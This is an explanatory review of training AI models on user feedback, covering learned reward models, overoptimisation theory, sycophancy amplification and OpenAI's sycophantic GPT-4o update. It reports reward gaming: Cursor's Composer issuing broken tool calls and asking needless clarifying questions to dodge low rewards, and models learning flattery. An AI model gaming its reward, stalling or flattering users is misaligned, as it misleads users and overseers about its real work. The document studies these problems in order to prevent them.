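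WildReward did about as well as conventional reward models overall, but its strengths differed. On a test where style and length can mislead the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter version picked the better answer 69.7% of the time, against 62.8% for the best of eight rivals. On RewardBench, an older general test, it scored 86.0%, against 95.1% for the best rival. Both tests compare answers to the same prompt, so WildReward can't have scored well just by recognising pleasant conversations, which was a concern with the heart model.

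Training with the reward also improved a model. The team had Llama 3.1 8B write eight answers to each prompt, then used DPO to train it to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model scored the answers. Accuracy on school maths problems, which doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, rose from 83.6% to 87.9%. When the team used answers written before training began, the average rose only to 58.6.

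The "positive engagement" level is a weak point because an assistant could prompt follow-up questions by leaving out half of the answer. The team checked 100 labels and found few errors, but the check covered answers written by earlier assistants, not by a policy trained to raise the score.

### Rewriting the answer with the user's correction

WildReward reduces a message to a level of satisfaction and discards the rest. Jin and colleagues, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, also use what the user asked for:

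1. A language model finds messages in which the user retries a request with feedback, such as "add some numbers".
2. The assistant rewrites its earlier answer to follow that feedback.
3. A reward model compares the two versions, and the team discards rewrites that score below the original. A second filter removes other low-quality examples.
4. DPO trains the assistant to prefer the rewrite to the original, given the conversation up to the first answer and a short summary of the user's preferences.

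The summary, called a persona, comes from the user's past conversations. In a sample of 5,000 users, a language model judged that 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers a beginner could follow. A persona supplies some of the hidden context that an ordinary reward model lacks, so the assistant doesn't have to aim its answers between the two groups.

The second version of the method works for requests that never received feedback. The assistant writes 64 answers to each request, and a reward model that also takes the persona as input scores them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a training pair.

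To test both versions, the team held out the last five conversations of 100 users. They used OpenAI's o3 model to judge, from each user's earlier history, whether that user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original one. The table also gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test without user histories. All versions started from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's original answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length |
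|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% | 77.9% |

On the personalised test, rewrites guided by user feedback raised the win rate by 19.5 points, compared with 13.8 points for rewrites made without the feedback. The feedback itself therefore added about 6 points on this test, and it added almost nothing on the general one. Giving the assistant the persona when it answered raised the guided version's win rate further, to 54.9%.

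Ten human judges each compared 50 pairs of answers, and they preferred the two new versions to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time. The judges didn't compare the new versions with the ones trained without feedback or personas, so their votes are stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for learning from users' words.

In a separate experiment on maths problems, simulated users pointed out which step of a solution was wrong without correcting it, and the assistant rewrote the solution. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users worked from human annotations of the errors, so their feedback was more reliable than the public's would be.

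Filtering had the largest effect of anything the team tested. Guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the personalised test with filtering and 2.5 without it. Users sometimes ask for something harmful, contradict their first request or complain about a good answer. A conventional reward model filters out many of these cases, so the method still depends on one.

### Why other studies found little benefit

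Liu and colleagues tried a similar idea with less success. They had GPT-4o-mini answer requests that had drawn complaints, once with the user's feedback and once without it. A reward model given the feedback scored the answer written with feedback higher only 48% of the time. When the reward model was given only the original request, the figure fell to 19%.

They then trained small models to imitate each set of answers. The results for Vicuna-7B show the pattern.

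| Source of conversations | Training answers | Short questions (out of 10) | Harder real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| LMSYS | From scratch | 6.53 | 28.7 |
| LMSYS | Guided by feedback | 6.68 | 24.5 |
| WildChat | From scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| WildChat | Guided by feedback | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Feedback helped on short questions and hurt on harder ones. One explanation the researchers offer is that the harder requests were already detailed and clear. A user's correction often adds a wish missing from the first message. A model trained to satisfy that wish from the first message alone therefore learns to guess at unstated needs, even when the instructions are complete.

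In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found that only 47.9% of the negative feedback in their data applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but the next person who asks for pasta may want meat.

They also blame the way researchers judge the results. They kept only feedback that applied to everyone and had two models revise the criticised answers with and without it. The stronger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and the weaker one in 53% and 26%. Yet a language model that compared the two versions without seeing the feedback often preferred the one written without it. When only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that version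 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one.

Another language model decided whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed poorly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The team got firmer evidence from a controlled experiment in which they planted errors in good answers, such as a reversed condition in code. Here the automatic verdicts matched human ones well. Feedback raised the stronger model's repair rate from 86% to 96%. When only the answer revised with feedback fixed the error, the judge preferred that answer in 55% of cases. The judge tended to miss the errors that the model couldn't find without feedback, and to reward changes of style instead. None of these experiments trained a model on the feedback, so they show that the feedback contains useful information but not that a model will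 learn it through training.

These studies conflict less than they seem to. Feedback from one user helps most when the assistant knows something about that user and the test takes this into account. Jin and colleagues also found almost no benefit from the user's words on general tests. Their filtered pairs and DPO probably explain part of their better results, since they gained less from imitating the chosen answers, the method Liu and colleagues used. WildReward avoids some of the trouble by using messages only to learn a reward, which it then applies to new answers. The practical lesson for developers is to remove personal wishes from general training data, or to train on them only together with information about the user.

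### Satisfaction with AI search overviews

Searchers rarely reply to the AI-written summaries that now appear above search results. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, by researchers at Renmin University of China and the search company Baidu, therefore tries to infer searchers' satisfaction from what they do on the page. Its larger dataset has 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, each with a one-to-five rating the user gave in a pop-up. The smaller dataset has 554 searches by 31 people in a laboratory study.

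In ordinary web search, spending more than 30 seconds on a page usually counts as a good sign, but below an AI overview it may mean that the overview failed and the page had the answer. The paper's method, STaRS, therefore gives a language model the query, the overview, the text of the pages the user saw or opened, and a written description of about four behaviours per search. These include how long the overview was on screen, which results the user clicked and whether they searched again. The model first explains what each behaviour suggests and marks it as positive, negative or neutral, then predicts the rating.

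On the larger dataset, the researchers also trained the model with reinforcement learning. An exact prediction received the full reward for accuracy, and each point of error subtracted a quarter of the full reward. The model could predict the rating correctly while misinterpreting the clicks, so the researchers added a reward for interpreting individual behaviours correctly. They took the correct interpretations from a stronger model, keeping only explanations that led to the user's actual rating and only behaviours whose removal changed the predicted rating by at least one point.

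| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that sees only the query and overview | 0.35 | 1.36 |
| Decision trees that use behaviour and a quality score | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| STaRS | 0.46 | 1.08 |

Behaviour clearly adds information, but the predictions are still rough. A correlation of 0.46 means that they account for about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and an error of one point can make a neutral user look satisfied. With the five ratings treated as separate classes, STaRS scored only 0.26 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The predictions would be very noisy as rewards for individual answers, but averages over many searches could still help a company compare two versions of an overview, provided that the errors don't favour one version. The training data also came from people who answered a pop-up,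 and their behaviour may differ from everyone else's.

### Accepted and rejected code

Code editors have a clearer signal, because pressing Tab to accept a suggestion is a deliberate choice. Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues contrast Cursor's approach with a filter found in GitHub Copilot in 2022, which apparently estimated the chance of acceptance from 11 features and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the model that writes the suggestions to learn when not to make one. The reward Cursor uses in practice also accounts for a suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the file.

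Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose 28%. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with the benefit of fewer interruptions.

A rejection is harder to record than an acceptance, because most programmers reject a suggestion by continuing to type. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this loop in which the software logs a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This rule penalises suggestions that take time to read, however good they are, because a programmer who reads one for 11 seconds before accepting it is counted as having rejected it.

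Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits whole files and runs commands, so users can't rate its work with one keystroke. Jackson and colleagues used broader signals from users' responses. In the A/B test they reported, the resulting version's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. This version also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

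Training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work:

- **Broken tool calls.** Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls. The engineers originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue broken ones on tasks it was likely to fail. They fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.
- **Needless questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The engineers noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

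Both faults arise for the same reason that Tab learned to show nothing. In a policy-gradient update, a discarded example has the same effect as a reward of zero. If attempting a hard task has an expected reward of −0.1, any action that earns zero is better. The engineers wanted Tab to show nothing in such cases, but Composer earned zero by issuing a broken command or asking an unnecessary question.

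Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in simulation, because users who want their work done will object. This is plausible for a broken command, which users notice, but less convincing for an edit that works today and causes a fault next month, since Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but clearer, because users will judge a finished result.

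### Reactions of unknown meaning

Pressing Tab in Cursor accepts a suggestion, and a language model can interpret "that's wrong", but some signals have no agreed meaning, such as one person's gestures or the way a particular user scrolls. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) showed that a system can sometimes learn what such reactions mean and how to act on them at the same time, without seeing a reward.

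In this set-up, the system observes a situation, picks an action and sees the user's reaction. The reaction depends on a hidden reward, which is 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 if not. The system learns a policy together with a decoder, which gives each reaction a score between 0 and 1. The key assumption is conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the user is satisfied, the reaction does not depend on the situation or the action, so a satisfied user reacts in the same range of ways whatever the system did.

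Write V for the share of a policy's actions that satisfy the user, m₁ for the decoder's average score when users are satisfied, and m₀ for its average when they aren't. Because of the assumption, m₁ and m₀ are the same for every policy, so

average decoded score = V × m₁ + (1 − V) × m₀.

Subtracting the average score of a policy that acts at random gives

advantage over random = (V − V_random) × (m₁ − m₀).

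The system searches for the policy and decoder that make this product largest. It could read every reaction backwards, because two negative factors also give a positive product. A second assumption, that random actions usually fail, prevents this. With ten possible actions of which one is right, V_random is 0.1. A perfect policy with a correct decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while a policy that is always wrong, paired with a reversed decoder, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. With two actions, both pairs would score 0.5, and the system couldn't distinguish satisfaction from dissatisfaction.

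Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The system guessed which digit an image showed and received another handwritten digit in reply, a 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong. Nobody told it what these replies meant. It reached 82% accuracy, compared with 86% for a bandit algorithm trained on the true rewards and 10% for random guessing.

Real reactions often violate the independence assumption. Suppose people write "haha" after jokes whether or not the joke answered their question. The decoder can give "haha" a score of 1, and a policy that answers everything with a joke will then look far better than random. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024) addressed this in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* by training the decoder to enforce the independence condition, using a measure of how much information the reaction still carries about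 the situation and action once the decoded reward is known. This improved results in their experiments. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes the assumption to let reactions depend on the action as well as the reward.

Neither version suits a recommender whose users express themselves differently. Maghakian and colleagues let reactions depend on the user, but assume that each user shows satisfaction, indifference or dislike in the same way for all content. Their method predicts which item the system showed from the user and the reaction. If users are indifferent more than half the time, an indifferent reaction can't make any item more than twice as likely as it was before:

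P(item | indifferent) = P(indifferent | item) × P(item) / P(indifferent) < 2 × P(item).

A reaction that more than doubles an item's probability must therefore show satisfaction or dislike. Engineers tell the two apart by supplying one signal they know is negative, such as an angry emoji.

The third state, dislike, proved necessary in practice. On data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, a version with only "satisfied" and "not satisfied" states led to 34% more dislikes than the company's hand-designed reward, because it counted strong negative reactions as success. The three-state version roughly matched the hand-designed reward, and it got more clicks and fewer dislikes than a policy trained on clicks. It still assumes that a user reacts the same way to all content, so it could misinterpret someone who leaves laughing emojis under comedies they enjoy but says nothing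 after a documentary they admire.

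## Why optimising a learned reward too hard makes results worse

Every reward described so far scores most outputs correctly and some incorrectly. If a company uses the reward only to compare two finished versions of a system, many of these errors average out. But training searches for high-scoring outputs, and some of these score highly only because the reward model overrates them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

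The usual argument for expecting overoptimisation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reward model scores some outputs wrongly.
2. Optimisation moves the policy towards outputs with high scores.
3. Among outputs with high scores, more are overrated than underrated.
4. Therefore, past some point, the score keeps rising but the true goal does not.

A reward learned from user feedback almost certainly contains some error, because the feedback has label noise and selection bias. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. According to the summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), they proved that two rewards that don't rank every policy identically are unhackable over all possible policies only if one of them is constant. So almost any error, even a small one, leaves room for a harmful change,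 but the theorem doesn't establish whether training will lead to that change or how far the true reward would fall.

The second premise is true by design, although developers can limit how far the policy moves. The third is a selection effect. An output can get a high score by being good or by being overrated, so overrated outputs are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. The error that matters is relative to the alternatives, so a reward model that scores a justified refusal too low has the same effect on training as one that scores the harmful answer too high.

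However, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises show that high scores exaggerate how good the outputs are, but the outputs could still be getting better.

### Normal errors slow progress without reversing it

Suppose that score = value + error, where value and error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

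expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error).

If value and error both have a variance of 1, they contribute equally to a high score, so an output that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5. If the error variance is 4, error accounts for four-fifths of the score and the expected value is 0.6. In both cases, outputs with higher scores are still better on average, so optimising the score doesn't make results worse, but it improves them by less than the score increases.

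Other kinds of error can make results worse. The table compares two reward models used for best-of-n, where the answers' true values have a variance of 1. One model has normally distributed errors with a variance of 1. The other scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right and the remaining one 10 points too high, perhaps because it overrates a phrase.

| Answers drawn (n) | Normal errors: score | Normal errors: value | Rare large errors: score | Rare large errors: value |
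|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 1.5 |

The second reward model has an error variance of only 0.1, so it would score much better on an ordinary accuracy test. It also picks better answers up to n = 100. At n = 1,000, the sample usually includes an overrated answer, which is chosen regardless of its quality. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far a learned reward can be optimised before results get worse.

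### Four ways a proxy can fail

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four kinds of Goodhart effect that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish. The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the two examples about answer length come from Gao and colleagues.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy includes noise, so selecting high scores also selects noise | A team drafts basketball players on height alone |
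| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal in the usual range but not beyond it | Longer answers are better up to a point, and training goes past it |
| Causal | The proxy goes along with the goal but doesn't produce it | Informative answers tend to be long, so training pads the answers |
| Adversarial | Someone games the proxy | A policy influences the people who rate it |

The normal-error example is purely regressional. The assistant that learned to say "bye" because users give hearts at the end of pleasant conversations is an example of the causal kind. Adversarial effects occur only when the policy can influence its raters, and they raise separate problems.

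### Heavy tails

In the rare-error example, the value stops falling because no error exceeds 10 points. Once the top-scoring answers are all overrated, further optimisation selects the better ones among them, and the value recovers. If harder optimisation keeps finding larger errors, the value never recovers.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, independent of value and much more prone to extremes than value is, the expected value of outputs above a score threshold returns to the unoptimised average as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly shows that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with lower value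 among the top scores.

A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion is overrated by more than 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers 0.5% of the time and otherwise matches the reference model raises its average score by at least 5, with a KL divergence of about 0.07. If it instead uses answers overrated by more than a million points, it needs them far less often and gets the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0001. The policy can therefore earn a very large reward while staying very close to the reference model and serving users no better. With an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, a gain of 5 requires a divergence of about 5, however large the errors the policy exploits.

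Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that one of the models overrates. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring but limited, because a sample of 16,000 would probably miss an error that affects one answer in a million, and real errors are unlikely to be independent of value.

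### Valued features that the reward leaves out

Results can also get worse when a reward model measures everything it includes perfectly but omits something users care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers can measure only the first two, so only those enter the reward. True utility is the sum of all four. The four compete for users' limited attention, and the paper represents this limit by requiring that their squares add up to at most 100.

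The table shows one path through this example. We assume that the two measured features are always equal, as are the two unmeasured ones, and that no feature can fall below zero.

| Each measured feature | Each unmeasured feature | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the recommender started with too little of what the reward measures. Further optimisation takes attention away from diversity and well-being, and utility falls by 4.4 points while reward rises by its last 1.1 points. The final result is worse than the starting point.

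Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at some final state, every feature omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the system could give up a little of it to gain a little of something the reward counts. They also prove that full optimisation lowers utility without limit under two conditions. First, for any given level of utility, the achievable states that reach it lie within a bounded region, so no feature can rise or fall without limit while utility stays above that level. Second, an omitted feature can fall far enough. In the table the features can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited.

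Whether the theorem applies to an assistant depends on how much the assistant's good qualities compete. A warmer answer can also be more accurate, so rewarding warmth alone may not reduce accuracy at first. The two start to compete once the easy improvements have been made, for instance when correcting the user would make the answer less warm. The theorem also assumes that optimisation runs to completion, which no developer intends.

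Rewarding the wrong thing can be as harmful as leaving something out of the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case where the agent is rewarded for reaching the goal, but also slightly for reaching an intermediate state on the way. A long period without reward follows the goal, so the agent gets the most reward by staying in the intermediate state. Similarly, an assistant rewarded for asking clarifying questions as well as for solving problems might get the most reward by continuing to ask questions.

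### Gao and colleagues' curves

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters is expensive because each point on a curve takes many judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true scores. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

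The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The curves that fitted were

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a is the initial rate of improvement and b is how quickly that rate falls. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 22,000 lowers the score to 0.75. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found it also predicted results up to n = 60,000.

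Larger reward models could be optimised harder before results got worse, and b fell smoothly as their size grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models were barely better than chance. Four times as much new data gave a substantial improvement, but training four times on the same data gave none. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its performance peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

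Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects, since regressional effects alone can't produce it. Their curves probably understate the problem for a company that learns from users, because the gold model represents the raters and the experiment therefore measures how far a policy drifts from what raters would say. If the raters like flattery, a flattering policy gets a high gold score. The researchers acknowledge that their design leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the gap between people's labels and what they really want.

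### What later work confirms and revises

The same rise and fall has since appeared with other methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports it for selection at the time of use and for direct preference methods such as DPO, even though these don't use a separate reward model. With direct preference methods, it sometimes appears before training has gone through the data once.

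The effect of the policy's size is less settled. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a study of direct methods in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. But with some of the nine faulty rewards tested in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), the true reward dropped suddenly as agents became more capable. A stronger policy starts with better answers but can also find more of the reward's errors.

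Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where the quality of possible responses is normally distributed, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't raise the limit and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. More data raises the limit very slowly, since doubling the limit requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a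 trillion. A thousand times as many ratings, which a company might get from free user feedback, would add only about 7 to the logarithm.

To test this, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data firmly rule out only faster growth, such as linear growth. The pattern held when about a third of the labels were randomly flipped. But this noise had no consistent direction, so the test doesn't cover bias from a taste that most raters share.

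### How preference training amplifies agreement

A shared taste for agreement is the best-studied example. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it affects a trained policy. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Under the KL-penalised objective with penalty weight β, the best policy has

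new odds of agreeing = old odds × m₁ / m₀,

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over the corrections. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 higher than every correction. With β = 1, agreement rises to 29%. With β = 0.25, it rises to 65%.

Light optimisation favours answers that agree with the user over answers that correct them only if the agreeing answers score higher on average, but heavy optimisation can favour agreement even when corrections have the higher average, if a few agreeing answers score very high.

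A reward model can also give corrections a higher average reward than agreement even when most votes go to agreement. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the raters' choices gives agreement the higher average reward if the average log-odds of agreement winning are positive. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, where the false belief is dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so corrections get the higher average reward because raters' strong objections to agreement in the dangerous cases outweigh their mild preference for it elsewhere.

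Shapira and colleagues then measured this tilt in public reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, so the same optimisation can improve an assistant on most prompts while making it worse on a large minority.

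The researchers also conjecture, but didn't test, that the tilt is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. Every thumbs-up on an assistant's answer comes from the person who wrote the prompt, so if the conjecture is right, training on user feedback should produce more sycophancy than training on independent annotators' comparisons.

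Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models after each training stage. After supervised training on example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, the models were small, and other companies' preference-trained models had written some of the example answers, so preferences could have influenced the supervised stage too. The preference data did lean towards agreement for all three models, since the chosen answers were closer than the rejected ones to the models' internal representation of sycophancy.

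Studies disagree partly because sycophancy covers different behaviours, which can arise at different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, but they rarely gave up a stated answer because the user objected. Every version trained further did. Preference training therefore starts from a model with some tendency to agree, and whether it adds to that tendency depends on the behaviour and the reward. None of these experiments used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a live product.

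### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known deployed case, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes including better use of memory and fresher data.

Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process. It released the update because of the positive signals from users.

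The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI says the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users in the A/B tests were more likely to return daily to this version, and that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

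The case shows that a sycophantic model can pass a company's tests and win A/B tests. The A/B results were also weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward included those ratings.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy by itself. OpenAI calls the account an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". It has not published a comparison with a version that lacked only the thumbs reward. The version it restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so some of the behaviour predates the update. It is also unclear whether this was overoptimisation in the sense of Gao and colleagues' curves. Changing the weights of a combined reward changes what the policy is trained to maximise, and moderate optimisation towards the wrong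 mixture could have had the same result.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) gives stronger evidence from a later case, in which OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Engineers compared answers to the same tasks with and without these words, and found that a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality scored the answers with them higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to other responses, probably helped by the reuse of model-written answers as training data. OpenAI doesn't say that users' ratings played any part, but a similar comparison of flattering and plain answers would show how much the thumbs reward favoured flattery.

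### KL penalties and early stopping

Developers can try to limit the damage by restraining the optimiser, for example with a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but did not measurably improve the gold score. The researchers caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

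A penalty on total drift also does little to prevent a specific bad behaviour, because changing a small share of answers adds little to the penalty. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. A policy could make that change alone with a KL divergence of less than 0.02. A KL limit strict enough to prevent the change would also prevent most useful learning.

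Early stopping works if engineers can tell when performance on the true goal has peaked, but they can't tell this from the proxy score. Based on Aouad and colleagues' formula, they could match the permitted KL divergence to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. This is a sensible starting point, but the underlying model assumes no systematic bias. If raters favour flattery from the outset, training does harm from the first step.

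Fresh feedback allows a policy to move further before results decline. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add b × d × ln k to the gold score under reinforcement learning. The calculation rests on simplifying assumptions they didn't test, and retraining doesn't reduce the regressional part of the loss.

### Ensembles of reward models

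An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. Engineers can average the models' scores, or use the lowest so that an answer rates well only if every model scores it highly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles as a way to estimate uncertainty, since the models' scores tend to differ on unfamiliar answers.

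Knowing the uncertainty helps because some scores are more reliable than others. In the normal-error example, an answer that scores 3 with an error variance of 4 has an expected value of 0.6, while one that scores 2 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1. A cautious policy would choose the second.

The benefit of averaging reward models depends on how much of their error they share. If five models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors are independent, averaging reduces the variance to 0.2, and an answer with an average score of 3 has an expected value of 2.5 instead of 1.5. If half of each model's error variance is shared, the expected value is only about 1.9. If all of it is shared, the ensemble is no better than one model. Models trained on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will share their users' biases. According to the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein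 and others, cited by Aouad and colleagues, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the exploitation of reward errors.

### Constraints instead of weighted sums

Most developers combine rewards in a weighted sum, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's primary reward by 0.5 and raises its thumbs reward by 1. Training then encourages flattery whenever the weight on thumbs is more than half the weight on the primary reward. If developers instead maximise the thumbs reward on condition that the average primary reward doesn't fall, gains in primary reward elsewhere must make up for what flattery loses. They can also apply the condition to each prompt, which leaves less room for such trades.

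Shapira and colleagues derive a constraint aimed at sycophancy itself. It requires that training make the policy no more likely to agree with a false belief than the reference model was, and changes the trained policy as little as possible otherwise. The solution is to subtract a penalty from the reward of each agreeing answer:

penalty = β × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative.

In the earlier example, where agreeing answers scored 0.5 too high, the penalty is also 0.5. The method applies no penalty to prompts where the reward model already favours corrections, so it does not interfere with useful training.

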